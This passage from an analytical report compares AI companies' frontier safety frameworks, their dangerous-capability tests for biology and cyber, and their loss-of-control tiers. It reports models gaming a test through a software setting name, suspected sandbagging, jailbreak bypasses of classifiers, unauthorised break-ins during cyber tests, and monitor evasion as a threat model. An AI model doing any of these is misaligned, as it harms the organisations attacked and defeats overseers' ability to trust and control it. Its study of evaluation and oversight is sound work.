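Many harms to rights or society don't fit those units. Suppose thousands of employers use a model that ranks women's job applications slightly too low. The lost wages might add up to more than $1 billion, but no single incident would have caused them. Families allege in lawsuits against OpenAI and Google that chatbots contributed to deaths, but those deaths happened one at a time, after separate conversations. There is no agreed way to convert a breach of privacy or the silencing of a newspaper into deaths or dollars.

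OpenAI's definition doesn't formally exclude such harms. OpenAI introduces the figures with "including", so they are an example rather than a minimum. It also says that the definition "currently addresses" four categories, so it could add discrimination as a fifth without changing the definition. But its staff can't tell from the definition how much discrimination would be severe, and the four current categories are exactly the Code's four specified risks.

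The list shows that OpenAI does not apply the figures strictly. Its entry for harmful manipulation includes election interference, which can do great damage without killing anyone or destroying property. OpenAI seems to have included manipulation because the Code requires signatories to assess it. The entry for loss of control takes the inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" from the Code and the references to murder, assault, extortion and theft from SB 53. A risk such as discrimination is less likely to be listed, because the Code doesn't require signatories to assess it and the figures are a poor measure of its harm.

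OpenAI's process for finding risks probably favours the same kinds of harm. The company relies on its own research and on advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. This list of advisers is almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's, with the European Commission added. OpenAI names no consumer groups or rights organisations, which would be more likely to raise harms that build up gradually.

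OpenAI may have left out discrimination because it concluded that weaker models cause it just as often. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. That would be a better reason than the absence of deaths, but OpenAI's public framework contains no explanation for covering only four risks.

OpenAI also doesn't appear to use the figures when deciding whether to release a model. It bases that decision on risk tiers, which describe what a model can do, and it doesn't explain how any tier relates to 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The public text has no tiers for harmful manipulation.

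Anthropic uses nearly the same formula. According to the Future of Life Institute, its compliance framework defines systemic risks as risks of "large-scale harm", "including but not limited to" more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in financial damage. Anthropic then lists the same four categories as OpenAI. The institute also reports that new laws in New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk the same way California's does. This gives companies another reason to use these figures.

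### What the other frameworks cover

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for misalignment and machine-learning research. It contains no figures for deaths or damage. Some of its terms also appear in the Code, including "high-impact capabilities" and models' "propensities" and "affordances". Google says it will keep assessing whether severe or significant risks could arise in other areas.

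Google's April 2026 update added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google applies these to CBRN and to models that could evade oversight, and says it may extend them to other risks. Of the frameworks compared here, this one could most easily accommodate an open category, since a harm would not have to be catastrophic to get a threshold. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new thresholds but calls the governance section thin.

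Google also has thresholds for models that speed up or automate AI research. One reason it gives is that such models might "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". This is the closest any of the companies comes to a tier for harm to "society as a whole", but it concerns only society's control over AI.

Meta's April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation. Meta has not signed the Code, so the Code does not require it to include that risk.

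Meta is unusually open about how it selects risks, so readers can see why it would exclude one. Its criteria, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, require an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, "net-new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Net-new means that the outcome could not happen in the same way without general-purpose AI. Biased hiring would probably fail that test, because employers discriminated long before they had AI. A gradual loss of press freedom might not meet the last criterion, because it isn't instantaneous and a country might reverse it. Meta also holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes, and designs new tests if it finds any.

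xAI has changed its framework several times. The version of August 2025 by xAI (2025) has two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control. It defines a catastrophic misuse event as one that poses a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The June 2026 version by xAI (2026) adopts terminology from the Code. It still sorts a model's behaviour into the same three groups as before: openness to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and abilities that can serve both good and bad ends.

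Microsoft and Amazon have signed the whole Code. Microsoft's document is called the Frontier Governance Framework, and Amazon's is the Frontier Model Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, checked whether frameworks covered cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Only Google DeepMind's covered all four, so Microsoft's and Amazon's each left out at least one.

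Mistral had published no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, although it had promised one at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 and later signed the whole Code. Since the Code doesn't always require a public summary, Mistral may have sent a framework to the AI Office without publishing it.

In the table below, the rows for Anthropic and Mistral rely on the Future of Life Institute's comparison, and the rows for Microsoft and Amazon rely on SaferAI's study. The last column shows whether each company has a tier for any risk beyond the Code's four.

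| Company and document | Risks covered | How it looks for other risks | Tier beyond the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | Its own research; advice from experts, industry and governments | None |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | Literature reviews, expert advice, lessons from incidents | None |
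| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Continuing assessment of other areas | None, though AI research comes close |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control | Workshops with experts | None |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control | No formal process | None |
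| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Some of the four areas SaferAI checked | No explicit process | SaferAI reports none |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Some of the four areas SaferAI checked | Red-teaming may reveal new risks | SaferAI reports none |
| Mistral | No public framework | No public framework | No public framework |

Google and Meta both say that other company policies deal with the wider risks. Anthropic (2026) says it also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but lists them separately from the risks in its two frameworks. These companies may well test for such harms. But a bad result would not reach any tier in their frameworks, so they would not be required under those frameworks to delay a release or add safeguards.

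This arrangement complies with the Code only if the company has properly concluded that the wider harms are not systemic risks from its model. Otherwise, the company needs tiers or some other acceptance criterion for those harms. OpenAI's and Google's public frameworks contain neither for risks outside their listed categories.

### METR's model framework

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (August 2025), a sample text based on the Code, shows what a company could have written instead. It defines systemic risk by the Act's five types of harm. A company using it would assess the four specified risks and then look for any others that arise from its particular model.

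The company would then set tiers for every risk it identified, with safeguards for each tier. This is stricter than the Code, which doesn't always require tiers for the open categories. For example, a company that found its model posed a systemic risk of discrimination would have to describe levels of discrimination and say what it would do at each.

METR could be thorough because it has no model to release and faces no fine for breaking a promise in the text. The text also leaves the company to make the hardest decision, which is whether discrimination is a systemic risk from its model. A company could follow METR's procedure, find no further risks, and end up with the same four categories as OpenAI, but unlike OpenAI's, its process would require someone to consider whether there were other risks.

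### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

In the SaferAI study, the most detailed assessment so far, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each framework got between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

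Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best answer any company gave on each criterion would have scored only 51%. The scores don't measure compliance with the Code. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, and although some of their criteria resemble the Code's, they did not write them to match it.

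The results on how companies choose their risks are the most relevant to the open categories. Every company scored 10% or less on having a process for finding new kinds of risk. SaferAI was looking mainly for open-ended red-teaming, which the Code also requires. Meta's score seems harsh, because the company had already promised in its July 2025 framework to hold workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati technology company, scored above 10% for explaining why they had left risks out. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall with 24%.

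Cohere explained some of its exclusions. It left out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI systems because it considered the research on them too immature. A similar argument could exclude most of the open categories, since few of them have well-developed tests. It also makes a harm easier to leave out the less anyone has studied it.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. Companies can also remove specific thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained some, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them.

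Stelling and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the study. They scored written commitments, so a company with good private practices and a short document could score badly. A company could also score well with thresholds that are far too lenient. The scores involve judgement, although SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 of them. The four areas the study checked for don't include fundamental rights or the other open categories, so it is a poor guide to how well companies cover those.

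The scores are also out of date. SaferAI scored Anthropic on the May 2025 version of its RSP, which it chose over the compliance framework because the RSP was more comprehensive. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published new frameworks since the assessment. The closest later equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which uses SaferAI's four headings but replaces the percentages with letter grades from a panel of seven experts.

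In that index, Anthropic got a B− for its safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ the previous December, and Meta and xAI a D+. The 2026 reviewers credited Anthropic for its detailed definitions and tiers but criticized its retreat on pausing. They also complained that few companies used numerical thresholds and that OpenAI's leadership could overrule its safety advisers.

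The index sets out the Code's requirements next to each company's framework, which makes gaps easy to spot. For example, it finds no clear link between the capability levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and particular tests or scores. But it is a weaker guide to how companies have responded to the law. The institute compared xAI's August 2025 text, although xAI had written a new framework that December. It also judged OpenAI on the Preparedness Framework alone, leaving out the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

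## How are weapons and cyberattack risks tested?

Developers test the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks more fully than most other risks in their frameworks. They describe the tasks, publish scores and explain what they decided as a result. For biology, they often publish human experts' scores as well.

### Help with known weapons and with new ones

OpenAI and Anthropic both separate help with known biological and chemical weapons from help with new ones. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", if it gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat with lab equipment and no human help. The names come from OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness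 Framework, but OpenAI describes the second and third tiers of its legal framework in much the same words, so one set of tests can serve both frameworks.

Anthropic's equivalents are CB-1 and CB-2. It describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could replace the rare experts a team would need to make a new weapon. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had changed the CB-2 threshold by August 2026, so its verdicts on older and newer models may not be strictly comparable.

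Google DeepMind divides its CBRN thresholds by the size of the harm instead, with separate ones for severe and for merely significant harm.

### Four tests of laboratory know-how

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) shows how a company turns such a threshold into a score. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is a lack of practical lab skill, especially in working out why an experiment failed and in using tricks that scientists rarely write down. All four of its tests for the High threshold therefore cover troubleshooting or unwritten know-how.

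In three of the tests, the threshold is the 80th-percentile expert score, which is higher than about 80% of the experts' scores. In the other, OpenAI set the threshold at the score someone would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Type of test | Questions | Experts | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, selecting every true statement | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
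| Errors in published lab procedures, written answers | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | 60 | Most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures, written answers | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI reports that Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and it treats the model as High. It calls this a precaution and says that further studies of people working in real labs could change the conclusion.

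OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so it also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability. On the 60-question test, Astra's unadjusted score corresponds to 38 correct answers, below the 48 it needed. Counting refusals as correct adds 16, which raises the total to 54, above the 48 needed.

The upper limit becomes less informative as refusals increase, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some scores to its safety training. It could get a clearer measurement by running these tests on a version of the model trained without refusals, as it does in several tests for the Critical threshold.

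The human baselines are also less precise than their decimal places imply. The last test had 12 experts, so the 80th percentile depends on the third- or fourth-best person, and a different 12 could have moved it by several points. This matters less for Astra, which was 12 points clear of the baseline before any adjustment, than it would for a model close to the baseline.

Astra fell short of the threshold on errors in published procedures but not on errors in unpublished ones, which is surprising because it is less likely to have seen the unpublished ones in training. This is partly because the experts did much better on the published procedures, which made the threshold higher.

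### Predicting the results of harmless experiments

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI looks at different obstacles, chiefly having creative ideas and designing new pathogens. It asks the model to predict the results of low-risk experiments that scientists have already done, because building a pathogen designed by the model to see whether it works would be unsafe. Of the four current tests, two cover how changes to a protein affect its function, one covers which viruses can enter which animals' cells, and one covers how viruses that infect bacteria evolve. Three of the tests use unpublished data, so the model should not have seen the answers in training.

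Astra missed the threshold on all four tests. It scored 0.53 on the first protein test, where the threshold is 0.60 and a perfect ranking would score 1. It scored 0.40 on the second protein test, against a threshold of 0.60, and 0.45 on cell entry, against 0.75. The evolution test measures error, so lower scores are better, and Astra scored 12.6 against a threshold of 9.4. For the three newer tests, each figure is the better of two results, one of them from a version trained without refusals.

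OpenAI reports no expert scores for these tests. It set the three newer thresholds partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside specialists, and says setting them was difficult. These thresholds are informed opinions about what score would be worrying. Astra came closest to the threshold on the first protein test, but it did no better there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also retired two older tests, for reasons that show how easily a careful test can go wrong. In one, the model had to pick out the working protein designs from sets of five. Each set contained exactly one, and OpenAI did not tell the model this. But some interim versions of Astra worked it out from the name of a setting in the test software, which included the phrase "single_true". Anyone who knows that there is one right answer in five can score 20% by guessing, and the threshold was only 30%.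 (Astra's reported score was 0%.)

The other retired test used a second computer model to judge the model's DNA designs against those of a free design tool. OpenAI was concerned that a future model might raise its score by imitating the judge's mistakes, and that the higher score would not reflect real biology.

### The November models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company again rated its model High for biological and chemical risk. Scores fell slightly on the tests for the High threshold and rose slightly overall on the tests for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating but isn't confident. He worries that it may have underperformed on purpose, though more on general grounds than because of these scores.

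OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests that inform a rating and "additional informational assessments" under separate headings. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes descriptions of several new exploratory tests. One uses 21 private experimental results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. In another, by Sequitur Research, the model runs a simulated lab project that would take several weeks in a real lab, and has to recover from its own mistakes. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold score for this second test.

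The company also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of the model without biological safeguards. They played an adversary with no specialist knowledge looking for dangerous ideas, and gave the model short, open-ended prompts. Turner quotes them as concluding that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the details secret, but the public evidence is only two people's overall impression, and another pair might have prompted the model differently.

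### When the question sets run out

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them or helps rule out a danger. OpenAI thinks this may have happened to two of its four tests for the High threshold and is considering retiring both. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, so the company now learns little from these two tests.

One way to test these risks is an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people complete a task. Anthropic ran two for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. It combined them with expert red-teaming and automated tests for each of its two tiers. OpenAI also cites earlier uplift studies in real labs. But such trials are slow, and developers now release new models every month or two.

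Companies also rely on expert judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains why the company treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the older model. This is a sensible way to judge whether a model could replace a scarce expert, because an expert who is brilliant on average may still be useless for the job if they make certain mistakes. However, outsiders would find the judgement hard to check, and it depends on somebody noticing when the weaknesses disappear.

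When it assessed Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

The remaining option is to treat a model as dangerous without proof that it is. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology that year without definitive evidence for that rating.

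This rule is easier to follow at the lower tier, where a company already has the safeguards and can apply them early. Despite its doubts, Anthropic did not declare that Mythos 5 had crossed the upper threshold. It kept the model's CB-1 rating but strengthened the safeguards. It has since put the same expanded biological safeguards on Opus 5.5 as on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* criticises this gap between the official rating and the action taken. It proposes intermediate levels, so that outsiders could see why a company had added safeguards to a model officially below the threshold. The proposal would help outsiders more than it would help testers, since a company would still need some evidence to tell one level from the next.

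### A finding that changed the safeguards

The non-profit SecureBio tests OpenAI's models before release. The capability results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) are fairly unremarkable. The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of about 22%. It improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

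One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent can get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for this kind of help, and it also runs separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. With the classifiers switched off, earlier models refused every request on this test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

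The classifiers blocked every request when they were on, so ordinary users would have been protected anyway. But a user might bypass a classifier with a jailbreak, and OpenAI may switch classifiers off for trusted customers. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers.

SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and received the updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The process took 15 weekdays, compared with the Code's guideline of 20. It left time for a correction only because the evaluators found the fault within the first week.

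### GovAI's recommendations

In October 2026, the research organisation GovAI published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which identifies three obstacles to oversight. First, companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so regators struggle to compare their results. Second, they mostly test the standard public version of a model and give less consistent attention to special-access versions. Third, outsiders can see little of how companies monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings.

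The treatment of refusals shows how far methods alone can move a score. On the virology test, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% when refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% when they counted as right, so it refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio prefers to leave refused questions out. Applied to OpenAI's figures, that gives

55.8 / (100 − 7.3) ≈ 60.2%

The same answers therefore produce three scores that span seven percentage points. The conclusion doesn't change here because the threshold is 31%, but it could for a model that scores close to the threshold. SecureBio's own test of a pre-release version gave 57.8%.

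GovAI's first priority is for companies to evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access programmes, which give vetted customers a less restricted model. These programmes are now central to how companies release their strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models released on 9 November are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Testing the underlying model can show what it would do for a malicious user, but not how well the company vets applicants or what happens if someone steals an approved customer's account.

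Some companies already report tests for such models. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life-sciences model with trust-based access and has sections on biological tests, including the four for the Critical threshold.

GovAI also prioritizes four more of its nine recommendations. It says companies should set up procedures for monitoring biological risks after release and reporting incidents, report how well their safeguards resist biological misuse, report uplift in a standard format, and state in advance what they will do when a model reaches each threshold. Stating those responses in advance would have made Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 easier to follow. A standard format is probably the easiest improvement, since companies already have most of the numbers, but it would not make their tests equally hard. Some of the recommendations would need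 new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Developers test chemical, radiological and nuclear risks much less than biological ones. All ten tests that OpenAI lists under biological and chemical capabilities for GPT-6 Astra are biological. OpenAI prioritizes biology because it considers the potential harm greater, and it uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category. For chemistry, the High rating is therefore an inference. It could be too high or too low, because making a chemical and growing a virus require different skills. Anthropic gives chemical risk its own heading in the Mythos Preview card.

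Nuclear and radiological weapons get even less attention. OpenAI argues that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", because the necessary expertise is classified and the law controls information and equipment. It promises to keep researching how such threats might arise and to consult national security officials. The tiers in its legal framework currently name only biological and chemical threats.

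The argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, because a private company should not assemble secret design information to test whether its model can provide it. The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so don't need fissile material, the hardest material to get.

Other companies have much the same gap. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and only its compliance framework adds radiological and nuclear threats. The weapons section of its Mythos Preview card is titled "CB evaluations". The equivalent section for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 had CBRN in its title, but its threat models focused on biological risks. Meta and Cohere leave out nuclear and radiological risks, while Google DeepMind keeps all four types of risk in a single category.

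The Code requires measurable CBRN tiers, so tiers that describe only biological and chemical threats seem to fall short, although a company's confidential framework may contain more. A company could still report publicly on a classified nuclear test by showing the test to a government institute and publishing the institute's statement. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this approach for sensitive biological details.

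### Cyberattacks on practice targets and real ones

Cyber offence is easier to test directly, because testers can put real software in an isolated lab and see whether the model can break in. OpenAI again has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The third cyber tier in OpenAI's legal framework has almost identical wording.

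OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High rather than Critical because its models could find flaws and build parts of attacks but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by themselves. For GPT-6 Astra, it retired two sets of tests it had used for the High threshold because models had saturated them.

Astra immediately saturated one of the replacements, ExploitBench, getting the full score even at its lowest effort setting. The test requires a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory of known flaws helped. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that.

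OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws that nobody had reported before. The table shows some other results, including two from Irregular, an outside security lab.

| Test | Type of task | Number of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
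|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Analysing programs without their source code | 262 | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploiting flaws in software of the kind OpenAI uses internally | 22 | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 226 | 86 solved | 34 solved |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Long attacks with many steps | 10 | 9 solved | 6 solved |

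The table shows that Astra is much stronger than its predecessor. OpenAI gives pass marks for its biology tests but not for these, and the table includes no human baselines, so readers can't work out from these scores why Astra is rated Critical.

The more direct evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, standard tools and a goal, and allowed it up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack. It broke the public version after another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control in at most 12 hours.

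If the experts had stopped after the first success, they would have overstated what the model had shown. Checking the target against the real product took half a day and made the result much stronger.

Irregular's findings support a lower rating. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold also refers to "many" hardened systems, while the expert-led tests covered two. OpenAI could have used either Irregular's findings or the threshold's wording to argue for a High rating, but it chose the stricter reading. That was probably right, because a model that can break two well-defended products in a couple of days can likely break others.

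### How the cyber results changed a release

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Before it had finished testing, OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring Astra's actions and reasoning wherever it worked as an agent.

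By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. In one set of tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and planned a programme for defenders later.

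The tests were only part of the reason for the delay, because OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after other OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. But the restrictions on advanced cyber work follow from the Critical finding, and this is one of the clearest public cases of a test result changing how a company released a model. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical for cyber.

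Anthropic summarises the cyber results for Opus 5.5 without mentioning either cyber tier in its compliance framework. The model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, and Anthropic saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". OpenAI's threshold concerns new flaws in hardened systems, so a reader can't tell whether Opus 5.5 would count as High or Critical by OpenAI's standard.

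The abilities the model showed in these tests still led Anthropic to temporarily widen its safety margin against jailbreaks. Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would block more legitimate work until it could reduce their false alarms. Testing at this level also needs its own safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems during cyber tests. Irregular ran its tests of Astra without access to the public internet.

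## How do developers measure "loss of control"?

In tests for weapons and cyberattacks, developers assume that a person wants to cause harm and ask how much a model would help. Loss of control is the risk that a model will act against the wishes of the people who run it and that they won't be able to stop it, which could happen even if nobody intends harm. Testers therefore have to find out both what a model can do and what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

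Ability is easier to test than tendency, because a model that breaks into a simulated network once has shown that it can. A model's tendencies change with its instructions, setting and version, and they may appear only rarely. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without misbehaviour rule out only rates above about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a model handling a million tasks a day would misbehave 10,000 times a day. To rule out rates above one in a million, testers would need about three million realistic runs without misbehaviour.

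No model has caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, so nobody knows which test scores would come before one. OpenAI could base its High thresholds for biology on experts' answers, but there is no equivalent baseline for resisting shutdown.

### The Code's definition and OpenAI's

Under the Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework starts with the same wording and adds two items from California's SB 53: a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

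The additions make the category easier to test because they describe acts. A tester can build a mock company, leave a payment account within the model's reach and count how often the model takes money. But the acts don't match the Code's definition very well. Staff haven't lost control of a model that steals money if they can switch it off a minute later, while a model that ignores every shutdown command is out of control even if it commits none of the four crimes.

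OpenAI's definition also omits cyberattacks, which SB 53 lists alongside the four crimes, although models actually carried out unauthorised break-ins in 2026. The definition's phrase about evading controls may cover some of those cases. OpenAI's list of possible causes includes deception and self-improvement but not self-replication or resistance to changes in a model's goals, both of which are in the Code.

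### The companies' tiers

OpenAI bases its three tiers for loss of control on both how well a model works and how well it can hide what it is doing. The "written reasoning" in the table is the text a model produces while working through a problem, often called its chain of thought.

| Tier | Ability to work | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios; can recognise a test if prompted |
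| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI says the tiers "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially", except for the parts about AI self-improvement. The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, but OpenAI's public text does not quantify terms such as "reliably". A model may also advance faster in one column than in the other. For example, it could do expert work while remaining easy to catch, and the framework gives no rule for assigning such a model to a tier.

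If monitoring can't reliably detect that a model at Tier 3 is evading control, the developer's tests may not detect it either, so the developer would probably have to act on warning signs at Tier 2.

Anthropic divides loss of control into two "autonomy threat models". One covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model's behaviour or goals differ from what its developers intended. The other covers models automating AI research. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic supports a verbal rating for misalignment with a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the company's tests correctly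 measuring how its models tend to behave.

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalents are its thresholds for automating AI research and its lower tier for models that could evade oversight.

### How long a model can work alone

One common stand-in is the length of task that a model can finish without help. METR measures this as a time horizon, or how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the organisation wants better predictors of abilities that "could lead to loss of control".

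Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a longer horizon can do more before anyone checks its work. The horizon also bears directly on the first column of OpenAI's tiers. But it measures only ability, so an obedient model and a treacherous one could have the same horizon.

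The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. The models did worse when METR tested them on tasks that require judgement. When the models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

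The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the new 27-hour estimate had an error of that size, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

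Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He compares a horizon of 26.7 hours, reconstructed from general benchmark scores, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. By his ratios, models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

His comparison probably overstates the gap. His 26.7-hour figure is for 80% success, while METR's best figure is about as long but for only 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Even a much smaller gap would mean that METR's figures are weak evidence of how long a model could operate in a messy office. That is only partly reassuring, because some harmful acts, such as copying a password, don't take long.

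### Whether a model can automate AI research

A model that could do its developers' research might improve its successors faster than people could check them. This ability is the only part of OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers that the company doesn't call exploratory.

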